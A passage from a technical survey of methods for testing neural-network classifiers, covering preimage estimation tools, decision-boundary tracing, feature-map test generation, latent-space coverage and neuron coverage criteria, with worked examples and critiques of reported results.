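The test works well in experiments. On a task with eight inputs, in which one aircraft must rejoin another, RF-ProVe covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP covered 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned was wrong, compared with 3.4% without the test.

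However, the guarantee applies to each box separately, so among a thousand bad candidates, about one could pass by luck. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without testing fresh inputs if the box already contains 1,379 of the training inputs. Those inputs are not an independent check, because the tree drew the box around them on the basis that they all had the right prediction.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum for the share of the preimage covered, but the theorem requires enough training inputs to fill every small cell of the space. With eight input variables and their settings, this would take more than 10¹⁵ training inputs, and they used 20,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the 90.1%, which is an estimate from random samples.

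### Tracing a boundary in two dimensions

When a classifier has two input variables, a tester can follow the decision boundary and measure the area it encloses. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D black box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this using only the predicted classes.

EDGE starts with one input from each class. It classifies the point halfway between them, replaces the input of the same class with that point, and repeats until the two inputs are less than a chosen tolerance ε apart. The boundary must cross the segment between them, so both inputs are within ε of it.

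The method then walks along the boundary. It draws a circle of radius ε around each point and tests one of the two points where the circles intersect, always on the same side. The new point replaces the previous point of the same class, and the step repeats. If the walk reaches the edge of the input space, it follows the edge until the class changes again. The walk ends when it returns to its starting point.

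Goutham and colleagues applied EDGE to a small power grid with two renewable generators, where the classes are workable and unworkable combinations of output. The tests covered outputs of up to 10 megawatts from one generator and 7 from the other. EDGE needed 282 tests to locate the boundary to within 0.1 megawatts and 2,866 to locate it to within 0.01. A grid of test points spaced 0.01 megawatts apart over the same range would have about 700,000 points. For a precision of ε, the number of tests EDGE needs grows with the length of the boundary divided by ε, while the number of points in a grid grows with the area divided by ε².

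The curve in the two-input classifier is about 50 units long, so tracing it with ε = 0.1 would take between 1,000 and 1,200 tests and give the share of class 1 to within about two percentage points. The same number of random tests would give a standard error of about 1.2 points, so EDGE has little advantage if we only want the share. But running ten times as many tests would reduce EDGE's error by a factor of ten and the random estimate's error by a factor of only about three.

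The walk follows one connected boundary, so on the faulty copy of the classifier it would trace the curve and return along the edge of the box without finding the disc around (−1, 20). EDGE also doesn't extend directly to three inputs, because the boundary is then a surface with no single direction to walk in.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method guarantees, the number of varying inputs in the examples above, and the cost.

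| Method | What it guarantees | Needs the weights? | Inputs that vary | Cost in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Error below ε with a chosen probability | No | Any number | 18,445 runs for one percentage point at 95% confidence |
| Multilevel splitting | An estimate with an approximate error | No | Any number | About 41,000 runs for a share of 0.006% |
| Exact preimage | The complete preimage | Yes | 2 to 3 | 6,363 s for collision avoidance |
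| PREMAP | Every covered input gets the prediction | Yes | 2 to 784 | 10.8 s for collision avoidance |
| PREMAP2 | Same as PREMAP, plus confidence intervals for the volumes | Yes | 27 to 108 in the patches | 204 s on average for a convolutional network |
| RF-ProVe | A bad box passes with probability below 0.1% | No | 3 to 8 | 0.3 s for collision avoidance |
| EDGE | Points within ε of one connected boundary | No | 2 | 2,866 runs for the power grid at ε = 0.01 |

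Random sampling is hard to beat when a tester only needs the size of a fairly large region. The other methods are worth the extra effort when the region is very small or the tester needs to know where it is. Only the exact method and the two PREMAP tools can prove that a whole region gets the same prediction.

### When most of the volume is invalid

All these shares give equal weight to equal volumes. If most of the volume consists of invalid inputs, the share mainly describes how the classifier treats those. For example, if only inputs with y ≤ 0 were valid for the two-input classifier, class 1 would fill only 38% of the valid part, compared with 80% of the whole box. The problem is far worse for images, because nearly all of the space is static. A digit classifier might label 90% of that space as "8" and still recognise real digits perfectly.

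Smaller regions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a tool allows any colours in a patch on a traffic sign, most possible patches are random specks that no sticker or shadow would produce. Marzari and colleagues exclude image datasets from their experiments partly because they consider such regions less meaningful for safety.

PREMAP2 lets the tester give each sample x a weight w(x), so that plausible inputs count for more. In one example, Björklund and colleagues give less weight to patches with pixels brighter than the rest of the photograph. The cost is precision, which they track with the effective sample size:

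n_eff = (Σ w(x))² / Σ w(x)².

The effective sample size equals the actual number of samples if all the weights are equal. If only one sample in a hundred has any weight, 2,000 samples have an effective size of just 20. When Björklund and colleagues weighted the inputs of a small income model to resemble a real population, the effective size was about 4% to 7% of the actual number. In the space of all images, valid pictures are so rare that uniform samples would probably include none, so no choice of weights could help.

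Drawing the samples from real images avoids this. Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three apply to independent samples from any source, not just a uniform distribution. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh labelled photographs, its failure rate on photographs from that source is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

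## How can exploration be measured by features instead of raw inputs?

Nearly all possible pixel combinations look like static, but people could describe most differences between handwritten 5s in a few words, such as how thick the stroke is and how far the digit leans. Testers can compute features like these for each image and check which combinations of feature values a test suite includes. Using two or three features instead of 784 pixel values makes the space small enough for a test suite to cover.

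Measuring exploration by features discards information, so the measure is only as good as the choice of features. For example, two 5s with the same thickness and lean count as the same kind of test, even if one has a loop at the bottom that makes the classifier label it a 6.

### Choosing features by hand

A feature map is a grid whose axes are features of the inputs and whose cells record which combinations the tests include. *DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that generates tests to fill such a map. To choose features for MNIST digits, three of the researchers examined 30 images and agreed on four candidates. They then rated another 600 images on five-point scales and looked for formulas that matched the ratings.

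| Feature | Formula | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of pixels with a grey level above 127 | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves in the drawing | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, which the raters had also struggled to agree on. A correlation of 0.43 is fairly weak, so the rotation axis only roughly matches the rotation people see.

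### One place per cell

DeepHyperion fills the map with MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Mouret and Clune that keeps the best input found for each cell. It works as follows:

1. Place the starting inputs in the map. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the best fitness.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a small change to a copy of its input.
3. Run the classifier on the new input and compute its fitness and features.
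4. Find the cell that matches those features. Store the new input there if the cell is empty or if the new input has better fitness than the current one.
5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

For digits, DeepHyperion uses the DeepJanus score as its fitness, which the search minimizes. It also changes images as DeepJanus does, by moving the points that shape their curves.

The two-input classifier can illustrate steps 2 to 4. The features are x and y, and the grid is the earlier one of 24 cells, each 1 wide and 10 high. The search starts from (0, −5) and (2, 4).

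| New input | Variant of | Score | Score of the cell's current input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −6) | (0, −5) | 0.934 | 0.905 | Discarded |
| (2.5, 3) | (2, 4) | −0.998 | 0.964 | Replaces (2, 4) |
| (−0.5, −1) | (0, −5) | 0.981 | Empty cell | Stored |

The ordinary search in the first section tended to accumulate variants of (2.5, 3) because they had the best scores. In MAP-Elites, those variants can't replace inputs in other cells. The input (−0.5, −1) has the worst score of the three, but the algorithm stores it and is as likely to vary it next as (2.5, 3).

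The same kind of archive can also hold pairs of inputs. SETBVE, a 2025 tool for ordinary software, uses one to collect varied pairs that lie across a boundary. For the two-input classifier, the archive could have one place for each of the six columns of the box and keep the pair with the highest program derivative in each. It would then keep pairs from the gentle left of the curve even when pairs on the steep right have higher program derivatives.

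### Measuring a feature map

The simplest measure is the number of filled cells. Zohdinasab and colleagues also compute coverage sparseness, which describes how far apart the filled cells are:

CS = (1/|F|) · Σ_{i∈F} max_{j∈F} dist(i, j).

Here F is the set of filled cells, and dist is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells. The formula averages, over all filled cells, the distance to the farthest other filled cell.

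Coverage sparseness can fall as a search fills more of the map. On the 24-cell grid (six columns by four rows), tests in only the four corners score 5 + 3 = 8, while a full map scores 6.5 because cells in the middle are closer to the others. In a follow-up study, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) also measure the average distance between all pairs of filled cells. This average falls too, from 5.3 for the corners to 3.3 for the full map. Either score can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the number of filled cells.

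A cell's misbehaviour probability is the share of the inputs generated for it that made the classifier fail. A cell with few inputs could have a high share by luck, so Zohdinasab and colleagues highlight a cell only if its share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. They use Wilson's interval, whose lower end at the usual 95% level is n/(n + 3.84) when all n inputs fail. This gives 0.646 for seven failures out of seven, which is just too low, and 0.676 for eight out of eight, which is high enough.

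On the map of rotation and boldness, thin digits that leaned left were very likely to fail. This is more useful to a developer than a list of failures because it suggests what kind of training data to collect. However, the probability describes the inputs the search generated, and the search builds on inputs already close to failing. Real 5s that are thin and lean left could fail much less often.

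### How much of the map DeepHyperion fills

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and DLFuzz on a digit classifier that was 99.8% accurate. DLFuzz changes pixels directly, guided by neuron coverage. Each tool ran 30 times, for an hour each time, and DeepHyperion started from test images of the digit 5. The researchers placed every tool's results on maps with up to 25 cells along each axis.

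DeepHyperion filled the most cells on all three maps, up to eight times as many as another tool. On the map of rotation and boldness, it filled over 250 more cells than either competitor and found failures in over 250 more. Its coverage sparseness was also higher on every map, though only slightly higher than DLFuzz's on the map of discontinuity and boldness. This higher sparseness is not just the result of a few tests in distant corners, because DeepHyperion also filled more cells.

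The difference in the number of failures was even larger. With rotation and boldness as the features, DeepHyperion produced 7,292 failures per run on average, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. But a 25 × 25 map has only 625 cells, so DeepHyperion's failures average at least 11 per cell, and many could share a fault.

All of these counts assume that the altered images still show a 5. Zohdinasab and colleagues noticed that the classifier struggled with bold 5s in which part of the digit forms a circle, because these can look like a 6 or a 9, and some people might misread them too.

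DeepHyperion also tries to fill cells during the search, while DeepJanus looks for inputs near the boundary and discards many others. The follow-up study partly corrected for this difference by counting every input that DeepJanus and DLFuzz generated, including the discarded ones. DeepHyperion still found failures in significantly more cells.

That study also introduced DeepHyperion-CS, which half the time favours inputs whose earlier variants were added to the map. It treats all scores below −0.1 as equal, so the search doesn't keep making existing failures more extreme. DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failures than DeepHyperion on five of the six maps, including three for a simulated self-driving car.

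### Features extracted by a network

Experts can name the ways the digit 5 varies, but photographs of pizza are much harder to describe with a few numbers. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepTheia, which extracts features automatically.

DeepTheia passes each image through a neural network and reads the values from a late layer. The network can be the classifier under test or a separate one, such as VGG-16. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which these values vary most across training images of the chosen class. An image's positions along those directions are its two features. To vary a photograph, DeepTheia uses an image generator with a prompt such as "A photo of pizza", which is meant to preserve the label.

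Zohdinasab checks whether the features separate failures from correct predictions by computing the average cell impurity:

ACI = (1/|F|) · Σ_{i∈F} [1 − (p_i² + q_i²)],

where p_i is the share of inputs in cell i that fail and q_i the share that the classifier gets right. A cell with only one kind of result scores 0, and an even mixture scores 0.5. One failure among ten inputs gives 1 − (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.18.

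The table gives MNIST averages over ten one-hour runs. The first three rows come from DeepHyperion-CS and the last three from DeepTheia.

| Features | Filled cells | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Rotation and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| From an accurate digit classifier | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| From a poorly trained digit classifier | 357.1 | 0.169 |
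| From VGG-16 | 346.3 | 0.052 |

The features from the poorly trained classifier filled the most cells but were the worst at separating failures, so filling many cells doesn't show that features are useful.

Part of the difference in impurity probably arises simply because the poorly trained classifier was only 88% accurate. On ordinary test images, its features gave an impurity of 0.196, compared with 0.004 for the accurate classifier. A classifier that is nearly always right couldn't produce so many mixed cells, so the 0.196 figure appears to be based on the poorly trained classifier's own failures. More failures usually mean more mixed cells, whatever the features. Also, about 40% of the filled cells on the ImageNet maps contained only one input, so their impurity is automatically 0.

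DeepTheia was also run on ImageNet photographs of pizzas and teddy bears, for which Zohdinasab had not chosen features by hand. With VGG-16, its tests filled about 185 cells for pizzas and 159 for teddy bears in three hours. The ordinary training photographs filled more cells, 272 for pizzas and 251 for teddy bears. Generating varied photographs was evidently harder than generating varied digits.

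Automatic features have no names, so a developer can't read "thin and leaning left" from the axes. Zohdinasab asked people to compare four images from one cell with four images from different cells. In 78% of answers for both digits and photographs, they judged the images from one cell to be more alike. This suggests that the cells group images in a way people can recognise, but the study didn't test whether people could tell why the classifier failed.

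### Coordinates learned by an autoencoder

DeepTheia reduces each image to two numbers, which can hide much of the variation between images. An autoencoder learns a more detailed summary using two networks. The encoder compresses each input to a short list of numbers, called latent coordinates, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from them.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, base a coverage measure on a variational autoencoder. Training pushes the coordinates it assigns to ordinary data towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They illustrate the measure with dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 images of simple shapes. The autoencoder learned to represent each image's 4,096 pixels with six coordinates. Changing the first five appeared to move the shape sideways, move it up or down, resize it, rotate it and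 turn it into a different shape, respectively. The sixth had no visible effect, and the measure ignores such coordinates.

The method cuts each remaining coordinate into bins, so every test becomes a list of bin numbers. Counting complete lists is hopeless, because some of the datasets Dola and colleagues used have about 10^81 of them. They instead borrow a technique from ordinary software testing, combinatorial interaction testing, which looks at only t coordinates at a time:

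coverage = (t-way bin combinations seen) / (feasible t-way bin combinations).

For example, 8 coordinates with 10 bins each have 10^8 complete lists. There are 56 ways to choose 3 of the 8 coordinates, and each triple has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 bin combinations, for a total of 56,000 three-way combinations.

Each test covers 56 combinations, one for each triple of coordinates. Covering them all takes at least 1,000 tests, because every triple has 1,000 combinations and each test covers only one of them. Random tests need more. If the coordinates are independent and all bins are equally likely, 1,000 random tests cover about 63% of the combinations on average, and 3,000 cover about 95%.

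A thousand tests is far more manageable than a hundred million, but the score is less informative. A suite with full three-way coverage can still miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of four coordinates, such as a tilted heart in the top left corner.

### Filtering out invalid inputs

An encoder returns coordinates for any image, including random noise, so a tester could raise the score with meaningless inputs unless they are filtered out. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* reviewed earlier test generators and found that none checked whether their tests resembled the training data.

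Dola and colleagues filter tests in two stages. The first uses a score called likelihood regret, which measures how much the probability that the autoencoder assigns to a test image rises after a little more training of the encoder on that one image. The rise is small for ordinary images and large for unfamiliar ones. To set the threshold, the tester supplies examples of unfamiliar images. For dSprites, these could be handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and random noise.

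The second stage uses the normal distribution. With 8 coordinates, the middle 95% of ordinary data lies in a thick shell between 1.48 and 4.19 units from the origin. Tests outside the shell don't count. The tester can choose a different percentage. Dola and colleagues suggest 95% for less important systems and 99.999% for critical ones.

The shell also determines which combinations are feasible. Suppose each coordinate has eight equal bins between −2.5 and 2.5, plus an outer bin on each side. An input in the outer bins of three coordinates is at least √(3 × 2.5²) ≈ 4.33 from the origin, which is outside the 95% shell. Each of the 56 triples has eight such combinations, so 448 are impossible. Excluding them reduces the denominator from 56,000 to 55,552 and allows a suite to reach 100% without covering them.

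### Does the score track variety and faults?

Dola and colleagues applied the measure to tests from three generators on three datasets, and it worked with three kinds of autoencoder. Its score was more sensitive to differences between the tests than several neuron-based criteria were, and it rose with the number of tests that revealed faults. The link with faults is encouraging, but a larger suite will usually have more combinations and more failures, so the fairest comparison is between suites of equal size.

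The measure can also guide test generation. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) chooses combinations of latent coordinates, then uses a generative model to turn them into images. It can also target rare inputs by choosing particular parts of the latent space. Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* reports that CIT4DNN's tests reach 100% on the adequacy measure, but the tool's design nearly guarantees that result. The finding in *CIT4DNN* that the tool targets rare failures better than existing methods is stronger evidence in its favor.

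### Empty cells

A search that fills 289 of the 625 cells in a feature map may have covered more than 46% of the cells that can be filled, because an unknown number of feature combinations may be impossible.

Zohdinasab's experiment with simulated driving partly answers whether empty cells are impossible to fill or were only missed. She chose cells that DeepHyperion-CS had left empty next to filled ones, and ran DeepAtash-LR, a tool that searches for failures in one chosen cell. In ten-hour runs, it found an average of 4.7 roads that caused failures in the target cell for one pair of features and 7.2 for another. For a third pair, it never reached the target but found two failures nearby per run. DeepHyperion-CS had therefore missed at least some cells that could be filled. A cell that both searches leave empty could still be either impossible or hard to reach.

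Input Distribution Coverage calculates which combinations are feasible instead of searching for them, but it assumes that ordinary data follows a normal distribution. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that training may match this distribution imperfectly. If the real data leaves a hole inside the shell, the method will still count combinations there as feasible and require tests for them.

### Cell size and position

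Testers choose the size of the cells, and larger cells are easier to fill. Zohdinasab and colleagues recommend more than 25 cells per axis as a rule of thumb for telling failures from correct behaviour. To compare tools, they give every tool the same number of cells and set the ends of each axis to the most extreme values any tool produced.

This makes the maps comparable within one study, but not between studies. Suppose boldness ranges from 0 to 200 bright pixels and a tool fills all 25 cells along that axis. If another tool produces a single image with 400 bright pixels, each cell becomes twice as wide, and the first tool's tests fill only 13 cells.

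Whether a search finds a fault can depend on where the cells lie. On the grid of 24 cells, the faulty disc around (−1, 20) covers the corner of a cell that runs from −1 to 0 in x and from 20 to 30 in y. The scores in that cell fall towards the same corner, so MAP-Elites will tend to move the cell's input into the disc. If we shift the grid by half a cell in both directions, the disc lies in the middle of a cell, and the input will move towards the cell's corner at (−1.5, 15). The search will then find the disc only if a random change lands in it.

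### What the training data lacks

An autoencoder learns only the kinds of variation in its training data. If every training photograph shows a road in daylight, no coordinate will represent darkness. A test suite with no night scenes could score 100%, and if a tester added some, the filter would probably reject them as invalid.

*TEASMA* notes that Input Distribution Coverage counts only inputs that follow the training distribution, and treats this as a strength because it keeps unrealistic tests from inflating the score. However, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues that adequate testing may require some inputs from outside that distribution, since a system may face different conditions in use.

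Both arguments are reasonable, because the filter can't distinguish a meaningless image from a valid one of an unfamiliar kind. Dola and colleagues point to evidence that generative models can combine known features in new ways, such as producing realistic faces that weren't in the training data. That helps when the training data lacks some combinations of features, but not when a feature never varied in it. Hand-chosen features work better there, since a tester who knows that cars drive at night can add brightness as an axis even if every training photograph was taken at noon.

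## How do neuron coverage criteria measure exploration inside the network?

Neuron coverage criteria describe each test by how the classifier's neurons respond to it, whereas a feature map uses properties of the input, such as the slant of a digit. Computing neuron coverage requires access to the network's internal values, but no labels or hand-chosen features.

### From lines of code to neurons

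Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A test suite can't reveal a fault in a line that none of its tests run, so uncovered lines show where to test next.

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same lines of code, mostly multiplication and addition, run for every input. The behaviour that needs testing comes from the learned weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks, including digit readers, malware detectors and steering systems for self-driving cars, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code for each network.

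Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead. With a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test x in T) / (total number of neurons).

When some layers produce much larger outputs than others, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks.

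There is some evidence that active neurons reflect what an image shows. In a digit-classification network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

Still, a suite can cover every neuron and test very little. The two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate PREMAP has neurons z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). At the input (0.5, 0), both neurons output 0.5, so this one test gives 100% coverage with a threshold of 0. That input belongs to class A, so the suite has not tested class B.

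Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The classifier mistakes a face for a car only when both neurons are active, as with a clown's red nose. But a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would already cover both neurons, so testing a face with a red nose would not increase their coverage.

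### DeepXplore's search and its results

The DeepXplore tool tests several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs that they classify differently. At least one network must then be wrong, so the tool can find failures without labels. It starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c. It singles out one network, j, and changes the input to raise

Σ_{k≠j} p_k(x) − λ₁ · p_j(x) + λ₂ · out(n, x).

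Here p_k(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and n is a neuron that no test has covered yet. The first two terms push network j away from predicting class c while keeping the other networks predicting it. The last term raises the output of n, and λ₂ sets that term's weight. The tool calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the sum fastest, makes that change, and repeats until the networks disagree.

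Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 MNIST images with the coverage goal (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0). They measured diversity as the sum of the pixel changes between a starting image and the tests generated from it.

| Experiment | Diversity without and with the goal | Neuron coverage without and with | Disagreements without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9, 283.3 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 871, 776 |
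| 2 | 194.6, 253.2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 789, 680 |
| 3 | 170.8, 182.7 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 734, 658 |

The coverage goal raised this measure of diversity by 7% to 30% and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because many disagreements can have the same cause.

However, the distance from a test to its starting image doesn't measure how different the tests are from one another. In this experiment, the tool could only brighten or darken every pixel in an image by the same amount. A higher score therefore mainly reflects larger changes in brightness, and a suite that heavily darkened every image would score well.

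On a laptop with a graphics card, DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage in about 7 seconds for the digit networks, starting from nine images. It took about 44 seconds for networks that classify ImageNet photographs and up to 196 seconds for detectors of Android malware. For the image networks, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate, so the 100% excludes the neurons that would have taken longest to cover.

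### The choice of threshold

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the neuron coverage of standard test sets at four thresholds. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify images of digits, and ResNet20 classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
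| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

The threshold can even reverse a comparison. ResNet20 looks much better tested than LeNet-5 at 0.5 and much worse at 0.75.

A low threshold also makes the score insensitive. Usman and colleagues assembled sets of 800 digit images, some with only one digit class and others with up to ten. At a threshold of 0, every set had 100% coverage. On LeNet-5, a tenth of the test set was enough to reach maximum neuron coverage.

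Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, identify two causes. One threshold applies to all neurons, although some always have small outputs and others always have large ones. The rescaling also removes real differences between tests. In a layer with two neurons, outputs of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0 and 1, and so do outputs of 100 and 200.

### Sections, boundaries and top neurons

Ma and colleagues replace the single threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They then define several criteria, most of which use these ranges.

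K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, added over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).

Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest:

NBC = (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / (2 × number of neurons).

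Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions:

SNAC = (upper regions reached) / (number of neurons).

Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output is among the k highest in their layer on at least one test, and it doesn't use the training range.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 10 divided into five sections. Three tests produce the outputs (1, 9), (3, 9) and (12, 5).

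| Criterion | What the tests reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 on raw outputs | Both neurons | 2/2 = 100% |
| Multisection coverage, five sections | 0–2 and 2–4 for the first neuron, 4–6 and 8–10 for the second | 4/10 = 40% |
| Boundary coverage | The first neuron's upper region, with an output of 12 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Strong activation coverage | The same upper region | 1/2 = 50% |
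| Top-1 coverage | The second neuron on two tests, the first on one | 2/2 = 100% |

Neuron coverage is already 100% after the test (1, 9), so the other two tests cannot raise it. Multisection coverage is 20% after that test, 30% after the next and 40% after all three.

The number of sections affects coverage as much as the threshold did. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the MNIST test set covered 64.5% of LeNet-1's sections when each neuron's range was divided into 1,000 sections, but 37.3% when it was divided into 10,000. Each test covers at most one section per neuron, so the test set's 10,000 images could cover all 10,000 sections only if no two landed in the same one. Even if the outputs fell at random across the range, they would cover about 63%.

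Boundary coverage cannot always reach 100%. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so if its lowest training output is 0, no test can reach its lower region. If every neuron in a network were like this, boundary coverage could never exceed 50%. On LeNet-5, Usman and colleagues found strong activation coverage of 1.16% and boundary coverage of exactly half that, 0.58%, which means that no test went below any neuron's range.

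Both scores were low because ordinary test images resemble the training images. A tester can raise the scores with unusual inputs, but the formula doesn't distinguish a rare valid image from static that pushes a neuron beyond its range.

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria by adding 10,000 adversarial images, altered to cause wrong predictions, to the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images. With one attack on the LeNet-4 network, multisection coverage with 10,000 sections rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed, so the new criteria are evidently more sensitive. Because the larger set contains the original one, no score could have fallen, and adding any 10,000 images might have produced some of the rise.

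Scores from different studies aren't comparable even when the network and data have the same names. On LeNet-1 with the MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 43.3%, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87%. The two groups used separately trained networks and different software. Usman and colleagues report top-k coverage of 88.6% for k = 10 but 1% for k = 1,000. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, a larger k can never lower the score, so the software Usman and colleagues used must have calculated something else.

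### Patterns across neurons

All the criteria in the worked example consider neurons one at a time, so they would miss the red nose. Ma and colleagues also count top-k neuron patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer. In the worked example, the top-1 pattern is the second neuron for two tests and the first neuron for the other, so the count is 2.

A large network has so many possible patterns that almost every test produces a new one. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through two networks and got 4,999 different patterns from each.

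Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), originally a criterion for high-integrity software, to track connections between neighbouring layers of a network. A pair of tests covers a connection if one neuron changes between the tests, the other neurons in its layer stay the same, and the change affects a neuron in the next layer. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 such connections to cover.

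The score depends strongly on what counts as a change. On LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues measured 5.8% when the outputs of both neurons had to change sign, but 100% when a large enough change in value counted. They grouped neurons into sets to make the calculation manageable on large networks.

### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in 2019 to measure how much a test input differs from a network's training data. The method compares the outputs of a layer's neurons for the test input with their outputs for the training data. Different versions use an estimated likelihood, a ratio of distances, or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the neurons normally vary together. Kim and Yoo later co-wrote the 2026 review of a competing criterion discussed below.

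This addresses a weakness in threshold-based scores, which can give the same result for a familiar input and a strange one. But surprise has no upper limit. To turn it into a coverage criterion, its inventors set lower and upper bounds and divided the range between them into buckets:

SC = (buckets that contain at least one test) / (number of buckets).

Each test has one surprise value, so it fills at most one bucket. With 1,000 buckets, a common setting, full coverage requires at least 1,000 tests.

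Reducing a layer's outputs to one number can make very different inputs look alike. Suppose two neurons have outputs close to (5, 5) on all the training data, and surprise is the distance from that point. Tests with outputs (1, 5) and (9, 5) are both 4 units away and fill the same bucket, although the first neuron's output is unusually low in one and unusually high in the other.

### Neuron path coverage

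In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier criteria have no clear connection to how a network reaches its decisions, because activating one more neuron may not change the reasons for a prediction. Neuron path coverage is meant to fix this by considering only the neurons that contribute most to the predicted class.

The method starts with the network's score for that class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer according to their contributions. In every layer, it keeps the top neurons that together account for more than a chosen share of the score, such as 80%. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.

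Xie and colleagues find the paths of all the training inputs, divide those for each class into groups of similar paths, and merge each group into one typical path. They then compare a test's path with each typical path for its predicted class, layer by layer:

similarity = (neurons in both paths) / (neurons in either path).

For example, if the test's path contains neurons a, b and c in one layer and the typical path contains b, c and d, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The criterion again divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets, and the coverage score is the share of buckets the tests reach across all classes, typical paths and layers. A second version replaces similarity with the distance between the neurons' outputs on the test and their outputs on the most similar training input in the group.

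To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues set neurons' outputs to zero and looked for changes in the prediction. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, they used paths containing about 18% of the neurons in each layer. Zeroing the neurons on the path changed the prediction for 100% of the training images, while zeroing all the others changed it for 0.1%.

This is good evidence that the paths contain the important neurons, but not that every bucket represents a different way of deciding. A network with ten classes, four typical paths per class, five layers per path and 200 buckets per layer has 40,000 buckets. Each test can fill at most 20, so full coverage would need at least 2,000 tests. Many of those tests would need paths unlike any in the training data, which valid inputs may not produce.

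### NLC and the outputs of a whole layer

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) objects to dividing neurons' outputs into buckets or comparing them with thresholds. The paper's own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2023.

Yuan and colleagues list eight requirements for a good criterion. It should describe continuous outputs precisely, account for correlations between neurons, and capture both how a layer's outputs are distributed and where they are dense. The other four requirements are practical. The criterion should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run efficiently as matrix calculations, update with little computation after each test, and have no settings to choose. They also found that earlier criteria were slow, with the tools guided by them spending over 80% of their time calculating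 coverage.

NLC uses the covariance of neurons' outputs, which measures how much two neurons vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons, the score is the average absolute value of all the entries in the covariance table:

NLC_layer = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|.

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

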